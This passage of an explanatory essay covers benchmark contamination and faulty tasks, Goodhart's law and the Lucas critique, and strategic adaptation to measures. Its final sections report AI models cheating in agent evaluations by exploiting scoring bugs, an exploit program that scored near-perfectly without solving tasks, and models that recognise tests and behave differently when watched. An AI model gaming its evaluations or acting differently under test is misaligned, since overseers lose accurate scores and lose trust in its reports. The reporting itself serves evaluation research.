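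Contamination makes scores too high, and OpenAI separately found evidence of it. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores.

The two problems also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and its solution used the correct name. A capable programmer who had never seen the project's later history would probably have failed, so the faulty test gave an advantage to a model that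 had memorised that history. Tasks of this kind could account for 6 points of GPT-5.2's score.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) later measured the effect of familiarity more directly by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the problem, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, while checking that the program behaved as before and still contained the bug. The pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them the most. On tasks newer than the models, the same disguise made the models work longer but left their pass rates unchanged, so extra difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the fall. But the newer tasks came from a different collection, whose projects may have been less familiar to begin with.

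The drop also reflects both models' memory of particular fixes and their general knowledge of well-known projects. Even a correct file name is weak evidence of contamination. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths up to 76 per cent of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53 per cent for material outside it.

In February OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would use the benchmark for its public dashboard. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

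OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), this time because of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, while a separate group of engineers put the figure at 249, or 34.1 per cent. Most of the faults were again overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, which penalise good solutions. Tests that let an incomplete solution pass were the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark according to the agents, and 9.4 per cent according to the engineers.

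Scale AI then repaired the benchmark with Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they changed 391 tasks and discarded 89. They rewrote faulty instructions, and a second engineer had to solve each of those tasks from the new text alone. The table groups the tasks by main defect.

| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
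| Fault in the grading program or its environment | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Requirement that the instruction never states | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The 480 changed tasks make up about two-thirds of the benchmark, but the old version gave wrong grades on fewer tasks than that. In 223 tasks only the grading files changed, and many of those changes just stopped the program from running tests that did not matter. Some repairs still had a large effect. For example, no earlier run had solved a task about listing the applications on a Mac, but all five systems in the comparison solved it once the instruction said to remove ".app" from the names.

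The best system, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4 per cent of the 642 remaining tasks. Part of the rise from earlier scores comes from the repairs, so a forecaster who combined results from the two versions into one trend would overestimate progress. Memorisation may also contribute, since Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the projects and their fixes were public before the developers trained these models. Blocking internet access during the test stops a model from looking up a solution, but not from reproducing one it memorised in training.

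Some developers adjust their scores for memorisation. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which cites the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic searched for SWE-bench problems that the model seemed to have memorised and left them out of its headline scores. Any memorised problems that the search missed still count towards those scores. OpenAI prefers new tasks that experts write privately, which have no public solutions but cost more.

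### When preparation counts as ability

People who practise for an examination often learn the subject, and a developer who trains a model on mathematics may get a model that is better at mathematics, so train-before-test may discard a real improvement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and they don't regard it as misconduct. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at those Games. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal part of everyone's preparation.

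Whether the advantage should count depends on what someone wants to learn from the result. A company that will use a model as it comes, for work that closely resembles the test, should look at the unadjusted score. It gains nothing from knowing that a rival model could have done as well with practice. Zhang and colleagues agree that direct evaluation remains useful for judging whether a model is ready for use.

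A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data will supply the missing practice itself, so it should prefer model A in the earlier example, although B scores higher before fine-tuning. A researcher testing whether a new training method uses compute better should also compare models after equal practice. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all models equal practice, the apparent improvement since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

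The objection is weakest when the score stands for something broader than the task. MMLU, for example, is supposed to measure knowledge, and a model that gets better at choosing between lettered options doesn't know any more than it did before. For safety evaluations, the unadjusted score can also be too low. Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly on a test of clinical diagnosis until they had practised the format, after which they were about as accurate as doctors. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do if someone fine-tuned it would be wrong to rely on the low score.

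Familiarity with particular software projects falls somewhere between practice and contamination. A company whose engineers maintain one of the projects in SWE-bench benefits from a model that has learned how the project's code is organised, but gains very little from one that has memorised a bug the project fixed years ago.

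## When developers and users adapt to a known rule

Developers prepare their models for a benchmark because customers and investors act on the score. If the benchmark mattered less, or rewarded different answers, developers would prepare differently, and the relationship between score and ability would change. Most such failures fall into Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial class, in which people pursuing their own goals cause the failure.

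### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas made the general version of this argument a year after Goodhart's remark. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), criticised the way governments used large statistical models of the economy. Modellers estimated a model's coefficients from past data, then simulated a new policy with the same coefficients. But the coefficients summarise decisions that people made under the old policy, and those decisions depended partly on what people expected the government to do. In Lucas's notation, the economy moves from one period to the next according to

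y_(t+1) = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the government's current settings, such as tax rates, and ε is a random shock. λ is the policy rule that produces those settings, and θ is the set of coefficients. The standard models treated θ as fixed, but Lucas wrote it as θ(λ) because a change in the rule changes the coefficients.

His best-known example is the *Phillips curve*, the tendency of unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Many economists had read it as a list of options, from which a government could choose lower unemployment at the price of higher inflation. Lucas explained the pattern with a model in which firms sell in many separate markets. Each firm sees the price of its own product at once but learns about other prices only later. When its own price rises, it can't tell whether demand has shifted towards its product, which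 would justify producing more, or whether all prices are rising, which would not. It allows for both possibilities and produces a little more. Across all firms, this gives

output above trend = k · w · (inflation − expected inflation), where w = V_r / (V_r + V_g)

The constant k measures how strongly firms respond when they believe their relative price has risen. V_r is the variance of relative prices, and V_g is the variance of the general price level around its expected value.

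Suppose that k is 1, the two variances are equal and everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent. In a year when inflation is 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above trend, and in a year with no inflation it is 1 per cent below. A statistician who plots these years will find a reliable line, with output rising half a point for each extra point of inflation. If the government then aims for 4 per cent inflation every year, output rises by 1 per cent at first, but it returns to trend once firms expect 4 per cent, while inflation stays at 4 per cent. If the government instead makes inflation more erratic, quadrupling V_g, w falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the line becomes flatter.

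In this model, the formula that includes expected inflation is structural because it holds under all these policies as long as k doesn't change. The line on the statistician's plot held only because expectations stayed the same while the statistician was collecting data, so it isn't structural.

The error from ignoring expectations can be large. An investment tax credit, for example, refunds part of what a firm spends on equipment. Firms treat the credit as a price cut if they think it is permanent, but if they expect it to lapse soon, they also bring forward later purchases. Lucas calculated that a credit that is usually in force for one year and then absent for five would raise the amount of equipment firms want about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size.

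Lucas objected to using statistical forecasting models to compare policies that nobody had tried. He thought that his argument mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters keep adjusting their equations in response to recent errors. He also thought that people's responses were easier to predict when the government followed an announced rule that they understood.

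### Tests of the critique

Few economists dispute Lucas's logic, but it doesn't show how much coefficients change in practice. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) examined every article that a large citation index listed as citing Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence that supported the critique.

Ericsson and Irons also illustrated a direct test using British money demand, the subject of Goodhart's original example. It looks for times when an explanatory variable, such as inflation, began to behave differently. If the coefficients of the money equation depend on what people expect of that variable, they should have changed too. The coefficients stayed the same, and Ericsson and Irons report that numerous studies of other economic relationships had reached the same result.

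This is consistent with the failure of Hacche's M3 equation, because whether an equation survives a policy change depends on what it explains and which variables it includes. But the British result counts against the unqualified version of Goodhart's claim, that any regularity a government relies on will collapse.

Alogoskoufis and Smith found contrary evidence in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, which used more than a century of British data and almost a century of American data. The coefficients of their wage equations shifted substantially when inflation began to behave differently. The two main shifts came in 1914, when countries abandoned the gold standard, and in the late 1960s, as the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down.

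In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard studied the US Federal Reserve's turn against inflation in October 1979. He found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. This may be because bond traders can revise prices within minutes, whereas many wages are fixed by contract.

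Later researchers tried to explain why so many equations had looked stable even though central banks had clearly changed their behaviour. Rudebusch (2002) argues in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* that the changes in policy were too small to make the equations look unstable. He simulated an economy in which people anticipate policy, and changed the central bank's rule about as much as the Federal Reserve had changed its own. He then fitted an older type of equation that leaves out expectations, and it still looked stable.

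One of his simpler models shows how this can happen. A coefficient in it links output in one period to output in the period before. If decisions depend very heavily on expectations, a switch from a weak to a strong policy response lowers this coefficient from 0.65 to 0.37. If expectations play a smaller role, still within the range of published estimates, the same switch lowers it only from 0.92 to 0.88, a change that a few decades of data might not reveal.

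Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, blame the tests instead. The usual tests assume that the random errors in the equations stay the same size, but these errors became smaller when the Federal Reserve changed its policy. In simulated economies whose coefficients were known to have changed, the tests often missed the change. After Lubik and Surico allowed for the change in the errors, they found that the critique mattered in both the simulated data and actual US data.

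Economists had meanwhile built models that include expectations explicitly, hoping these would hold when policy changed. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, found that some of these models were less stable than the older equations they were meant to replace, and fitted the data worse. One such Phillips curve explained essentially none of the variation in US inflation between 1966 and 1997, while an equation based on past inflation explained about 81 per cent (the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the estimation methods differed). Even if expectations matter, a model that includes them can fail because it misdescribes how people form them. Estrella and Fuhrer add that stability under past policy changes doesn't guarantee stability under a larger one.

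The economic evidence is therefore consistent with some relationships barely changing when policy changes. People should respond more when the rule changes a lot, when they gain a lot by adapting and when they can adapt quickly. AI developers meet the last two conditions better than most wage setters do, because a high score can bring them customers and they can train a new version within months. How much their response distorts a score depends on how much money and effort adapting takes.

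### What it costs to move a score

Almost fifty years after his original remark, Goodhart returned to the subject with the financial economist Christopher Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). They consider a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest past data and then publishes it. People who want a high prediction, such as borrowers trying to look more creditworthy, can alter the information they supply, at a cost. This changes the rule's input but not the outcome the statistician wants to predict.

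In the simplest case, each extra unit of the input x raises the prediction by b, and shifting the input by m units costs (c/2)m². A person who shifts it gains bm − (c/2)m². The first units of shift are cheap, but each further unit costs more than the last, and it pays to continue until the next unit costs as much as it adds. That happens at

m = b/c

Shifting the input by b/c raises the prediction by b times that amount, or b²/c, and the person loses b²/(2c) by making the shift. If b is 2 and c is 1, everyone shifts their input by 2, gains 4 points and loses 2.

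The table shows the effect on two applicants, first when both face a cost of 1 and then when B's cost is 4.

| Applicant | True score | Score with costs of 1 and 1 | Score with costs of 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 12 | 16 | 13 |

If adapting costs both applicants the same, both scores are inflated by 4 points and B stays 2 points ahead. If it costs B more, B gains only 1 point and falls behind A. If the applicants are AI developers, A might be a company that already owns many examples resembling the test, while B would have to pay experts to write them. The average cost of adapting determines how much the scores are inflated, and the ranking changes because the costs differ.

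The reversal goes beyond Hennessy and Goodhart's main model, in which the cost can differ between inputs but not between people. They mention earlier research by Frankel and Kartik in which people do differ and the bias can't be eliminated completely.

When the statistician knows how hard it is to alter inputs, and it is equally hard for everyone, the correction is easy. The statistician subtracts b²/c, which is 4 in the example, from every prediction. The predictions are then right on average, but people go on altering their inputs, because anyone who stopped would score 4 points too low. The shift gains them nothing and leaves each of them the equivalent of 2 points worse off.

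In financial statements and similar cases, the cost of an alteration may depend on its size relative to the truth. Hiding 1 million is harder in a company with revenue of 2 million than in one with revenue of 2 billion. If altering a true input x by m costs (c/2)m²/x, people facing a rule with slope b inflate their input by the proportion b/c, so larger inputs increase by more. The statistician then has to reduce the slope instead of the constant. If b is 2 and c is 1, people report 3x, and the rule predicts 6x when it should predict 2x. With a slope of 1, people report 2x, and the rule correctly predicts 2x.

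Hennessy and Goodhart also give a general procedure for finding such corrections:

1. Choose a candidate set of coefficients.
2. For each person in the honest past data, work out how that person would have altered their inputs if they had faced this rule, and replace the true inputs with the altered ones.
3. Measure how well the candidate predicts the known outcomes from the altered inputs.
4. Repeat with other candidates and keep the best.

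The procedure is to choose a rule that suits the data the rule itself will produce. This requires unmanipulated past data, people who respond as assumed in the model, and knowledge of the size and form of their costs. If the statistician in the first example thinks that c is 2 when it is 1, they will subtract 2 points instead of 4, and half the inflation will remain. In the case of unequal costs, subtracting the average inflation of 2.5 points leaves A at 11.5 and B at 10.5, still in the wrong order. Restoring the order requires knowing each applicant's cost, which applicants have good reason to hide.

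Statisticians normally check a prediction model by testing it on past records they have set aside, but those records are as free of manipulation as the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that such tests fail to detect the bias.

*Ridge regression*, a common technique that limits the sum of the squared slopes to prevent overfitting, reduces the bias even when the statistician is not thinking about manipulation. If all inputs are equally hard to shift, and c measures that difficulty, the total inflation is the sum divided by c, so a tighter limit means less inflation. However, the statistician will usually set the limit too loosely, because the burden of manipulation falls on other people.

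Averaging several models also reduces inflation. Suppose one model has a slope of 2 on one input and another has a slope of 2 on a different input. Their average has a slope of 1 on each. With c equal to 1, the inflation falls from 4 to 2, and the cost to each person falls from 2 to 1. A leaderboard that combines several unrelated tests should benefit in the same way, as long as preparing for one test doesn't also raise scores on the others.

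### Cut-offs and the people near them

Many decisions depend on whether a score reaches a cut-off. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues analysed this case in *Strategic Classification* (2016). One of their examples is a school that admits children partly according to the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can improve their child's chances of admission by buying books that nobody will read.

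With a cut-off, only some people have a reason to adapt. Suppose a school wants to admit every child whose true score is at least 60, and each family will pay for up to 10 points of inflation to get a place. If the cut-off is 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more gets in. Children below 50 are too far from the cut-off to try, and those at 60 or above don't need to. If the school anticipates this and raises the cut-off to 70, it admits exactly the children it wants. But a child with a true score of 65 now needs 5 extra points, and loses a deserved place if the family refuses to pay for them.

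Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of moving from one position to another has a suitably simple form. For general costs, they show that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the designer has to know the costs. A legal threshold on training compute is also a cut-off, so developers whose planned models fall just above it have the most reason to adapt.

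### Retraining on the responses

A designer who doesn't know the costs can publish a rule, observe the response and fit a new rule to it. People respond to the new rule as well, so repeating this may or may not lead to a stable rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines when it does. A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a group of borrowers to default may charge them more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

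Suppose the percentage of borrowers who default is 10 plus half of the bank's last prediction. Each year the bank predicts the percentage it saw the year before:

next prediction = 10 + 0.5 × last prediction

If the bank starts at 10, its next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching 20. The distance from 20 halves every year because the feedback is 0.5. If the feedback is exactly 1, the prediction rises by 10 every year and never settles. If it is 1.5, the predictions are 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and the steps keep growing, although a real default rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Negative feedback makes the predictions alternate between too high and too low, and these swings shrink only if the feedback is between −1 and 0.

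Perdomo and colleagues give a condition for convergence that applies to much more complicated models. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that people produce when the model is in use. Retraining is certain to converge to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far D(θ) can move for each unit of change in θ. The other two constants describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. A larger γ means the loss curves more sharply around its minimum, so the best parameters move less when the data change. A larger β means a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss more. In the bank's case, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition requires the feedback to be weaker than 1. When the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it is not guaranteed to.

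A stable prediction is accurate for the data it helps to produce, but it can still be a bad one. When the bank predicts a 20 per cent default rate, 20 per cent of borrowers default, and half of those defaults result from the prediction. If the bank predicted zero and priced its loans accordingly, only 10 per cent would default. That prediction would be wrong, but the borrowers would be better off, and the bank might be too. The bank would never discover this alternative by checking its predictions against outcomes.

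A statistician who doesn't know the costs can also reach Hennessy and Goodhart's corrections by retraining. In the example where people inflate their input proportionally, the first slope is 2. If the statistician refits the rule after each round of responses, the following slopes are 0.67, 1.2, 0.91 and 1.05, which approach the correct value of 1. In the meantime, though, the first predictions are three times what they should be, and the next are little more than half. Each refit also requires the true outcomes. A lender eventually learns who repaid, but a benchmark organiser may never find out how useful each model was to its customers.

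### Developers who specialise in what the evaluator covers

A benchmark can mislead even when a developer's model really improves at every task in it. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Society cares about a large set of tasks, some more than others, and the evaluator wants the best average performance across all of them. But the evaluator knows only some of the tasks, and the developer may know others, such as safety problems found in private testing. The evaluator announces how it will choose the tasks and calculate the score, and the developer then builds the model it expects to score highest.

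If an evaluator that doesn't know every task publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on tasks outside it. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best result for society. They propose that the evaluator draw tasks at random and keep the draw secret. The developer then prepares for whatever it thinks might appear, which can include tasks that the evaluator doesn't have.

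A small example shows how the developer's expectations matter. Suppose that programming, mathematics and medical advice are equally important to society, but the evaluator has no test of medical advice. The developer has 12 units of effort to divide among the three tasks, and its score on each task is 10 times the square root of the effort it spends on it.

| Developer's estimate of the chance that each task is drawn (programming, mathematics, medical advice) | Score on programming and on mathematics | Score on medical advice | Average of all three |
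|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 24.5 | 0 | 16.3 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 24.2 | 5.4 | 17.9 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

A slight suspicion that medical advice might appear raises the average by 1.6 points, and a belief that all three tasks are equally likely produces the best result. Truong and colleagues prove in general that the loss to society is at most

4B · TV(μ, π)

where μ gives the true importance of the tasks, π gives the developer's beliefs about the draw, and B is the largest difference in score that two possible models could have on any one task. TV is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the developer's beliefs match society's priorities, the loss is zero. Otherwise the limit can be very loose. For the middle row of the table, it allows a loss of about 32 points, although the actual loss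 is 2.1.

The benefit depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator can test. A competitor that estimated this correctly would ignore medical advice and score 24.5 in every draw, against 20 for the developer with the broader model. Developers that learned the evaluator's habits first would therefore have a competitive advantage.

Truong and colleagues study this learning by repeating the game and having the evaluator reveal the tasks it drew after each round. In one version, the limit on society's loss after the developer has seen n draws from N possible tasks is 4B · n/(n + N). With 1,000 possible tasks and ten draws per round, the limit reaches 9 per cent of its maximum after ten rounds and 50 per cent after 100. Drawing one task per round would leave the developer more uncertain and keep the limit to 9 per cent after 100 rounds, but a score based on one task is roughly three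 times as noisy as one based on ten.

Replacing the questions doesn't stop developers from adapting to a test if the new ones cover the same kinds of task, because developers learn which kinds are tested. Adding questions from recent sources every month, as LiveBench does, makes memorisation harder. To keep developers working on a broad range of tasks, an evaluator also has to find the kinds of task its tests have missed and add them.

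The secret draw is consistent with Lucas's preference for rules that people understand, because the evaluator in this game announces its rule, including the fact that it will draw tasks at random. Only the choice of tasks is secret, so developers can still plan a sensible response.

Truong and colleagues use proofs and a partly simulated experiment to show what a developer who reasons this way would do. The earlier finding that newer models had mostly gained skill at multiple-choice questions suggests that some real developers specialise, but it doesn't show whether they neglected other tasks as a result. They may not have, since training on one task often improves performance on others, and a developer with paying customers has reasons to work on tasks that no benchmark covers.

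### Words that gave away AI text

Users of AI also adapt to published measures. After ChatGPT appeared, some previously rare words, such as "delve", became much more common in scientific papers, and in early 2024 researchers pointed to them as signs of AI-written text. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta tracked these words in the abstracts of scientific preprints. The use of "delve" and several other words dropped markedly soon after researchers publicised them, while other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", kept becoming more common.

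The continued rise of "significant" makes it unlikely that scientists had stopped using AI. Geng and Trotta suggest that some authors had begun to choose among the model's outputs or edit them. Deleting a word takes almost no effort (in Hennessy and Goodhart's terms, c is close to zero), so even a slight risk of embarrassment is enough to make authors do it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publicity, because the publicised words were also the most conspicuous. An author may cut "delve" because it sounds odd and leave "significant" because scientists have long used it. Developers also released new models during the period, and these may have used the publicised words less often, even before authors edited the text.

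Whatever the cause, someone who measured AI use by counting "delve" would have been badly misled. Suppose the share of abstracts written with AI rises from 20 to 30 per cent, while the share of those abstracts that contain "delve" falls from 5 to 1 per cent. If no other abstracts contain the word, its frequency falls by 70 per cent, from 1 per cent of all abstracts to 0.3 per cent, even though AI use has grown by half.

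Geng and Trotta still think that word frequencies can show how much AI influences scientific writing as a whole. They recommend paying more attention to words that were already common, including those that have become rarer because language models tend to avoid them. Authors are less likely to notice such changes, and a single common word is too weak as evidence about any one paper for readers to hold it against the author.

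## When the model under test responds to the test

Developers, borrowers and authors adapt to a measure because they know someone is using it. An AI model can also respond to a measure during the test itself. Many benchmarks now test *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files and searching the internet. An agent that can change its surroundings can sometimes change whatever determines its score. Models have also learned from large amounts of text about AI, so they may recognise a test and behave differently.

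These abilities can make a model's score a poor measure of the tasks it has really completed, and its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Either problem can occur without the other. A model that exploits faulty scoring wherever it finds it gets a misleading score, but its behaviour in tests is still a fair guide to what it will do elsewhere. If a model refuses dangerous requests only when it recognises a test, its score is accurate for that test but misleading about how safe the model is in use.

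### Scores without solved tasks

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, ran into the first problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The time horizon here is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software, and the measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

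| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The same runs can produce different time horizons depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three properly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if the cheating runs are left out and 60 per cent if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so tasks of this length are within the horizon only if cheating counts as success.

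If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the model finishes the work within the rules. This can understate its ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without one. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Excluding these runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the estimate's upper limit was more than five years of full-time work.

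METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

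The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that all five models it analysed sometimes tried to break the rules unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates between 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6 per cent.

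The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, so the standard error of each rate is between 1 and 2 points. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is therefore probably real, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily differ by chance. The rates are also lower bounds, because AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and it may have missed some.

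AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models allowed to reason for longer exploited flawed tasks more often, but the link was weak and varied a lot between models. METR says the wording of the instructions can also affect the rate. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular test and may not carry over to another test.

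These attempts did not necessarily inflate AISI's published results. Its staff read the transcripts from every capability evaluation it publishes, and as far as they know, no model has cheated without being caught, though they can't rule out a case they failed to notice.

### How far a score can be inflated

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how little some agent benchmarks do to prevent this. It wrote a program that collected points without attempting any of the tasks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the program scored 100 per cent, or nearly, on six of eight well-known benchmarks. It scored about 98 per cent on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73 per cent on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

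The following month, members of the team published a separate, more systematic audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent searched ten benchmarks for weaknesses. It found 219 flaws, and programs that exploited them achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, again without solving a task. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and a single benchmark-wide flaw is enough to make every score doubtful. The nine included SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's audits had mostly found tasks in these two that rejected good solutions, so a benchmark can reject good solutions and still be easy to cheat on.

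The audits show that models could exploit the tests, but not how often they do. Wang and colleagues required each exploit to rely only on information and actions available to a model under test, so a real model could in principle do the same. The evidence of how often this happens is less complete. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers and would have scored about 61 per cent without them. They also cite an earlier METR finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30 per cent of runs. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100 per cent on some tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked.

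AISI's rates differ almost twofold between models, so undetected cheating could change the models' ranking as well as inflate their scores.

### Whether a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for it in what a model writes, in its internal activity and in its behaviour, and their results differ widely.

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rate of 10 to 15 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. Rates for open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are mostly lower than Sonnet 4.5's. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites a study by AISI and the company Goodfire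 in which open models voiced awareness of being tested in about 3 to 6 per cent of runs. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found rates near zero in most of the open models it examined.

A model can distinguish tests from ordinary use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one version that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested the probe on real users' messages and questions from a benchmark about honesty. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe correctly identified which was which more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

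That figure comes from the best-performing layer in each model, and at some layers the probe did worse than guessing. Users' messages also differ from benchmark questions in subject and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences. Yet on the honesty questions, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The probe also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was no better than that of a random direction in the model's activity.

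*Claude knows when you're testing it*, a second-hand account of research on Claude, reports internal signs that Claude was aware of being tested but didn't say so in 16 to 26 per cent of safety-test transcripts, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of real users' conversations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were hardly correlated. A developer who reduces how often a model says it is being tested may therefore leave other forms of awareness unchanged.

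Heidari and colleagues mention a frontier model that voiced awareness of being tested so often that an outside evaluator considered its own tests unreliable and declined to assess the model's alignment.

### What happens to behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the measurement only if it changes what the model does. In the AISI and Goodfire study, models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in runs where they voiced awareness of being tested. Even at the highest figures, an 18-point increase in 6 per cent of runs, the average refusal rate would rise by only about 1.1 points. Unvoiced awareness could add to this, but nobody knows by how much.

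The 18-point difference may overstate the effect of test awareness. Blatantly harmful requests are more likely to look like tests and more likely to be refused, whether or not recognising a test causes the refusal. The same problem affects *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), which examined three reasoning models. One of them, Qwen3, carried out 14.5 per cent of requests when it showed awareness of being tested and 46.1 per cent when it did not, but the two groups contained different requests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* avoids this problem by comparing repeated answers to the same question. The model still refused more often when it mentioned a test, but the difference was modest and fluctuated during training.

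Other comparisons give mixed results. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an independent analysis of 32,170 runs, found that six models refused 7.5 to 13 points more often when a prompt came from a set labelled as tests than one labelled as ordinary use. The label predicted refusals better than anything the models wrote about being tested, although the prompts in the two sets may have differed in other ways. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance above 1 per cent, and another in which voiced awareness of being tested had little effect on behaviour.

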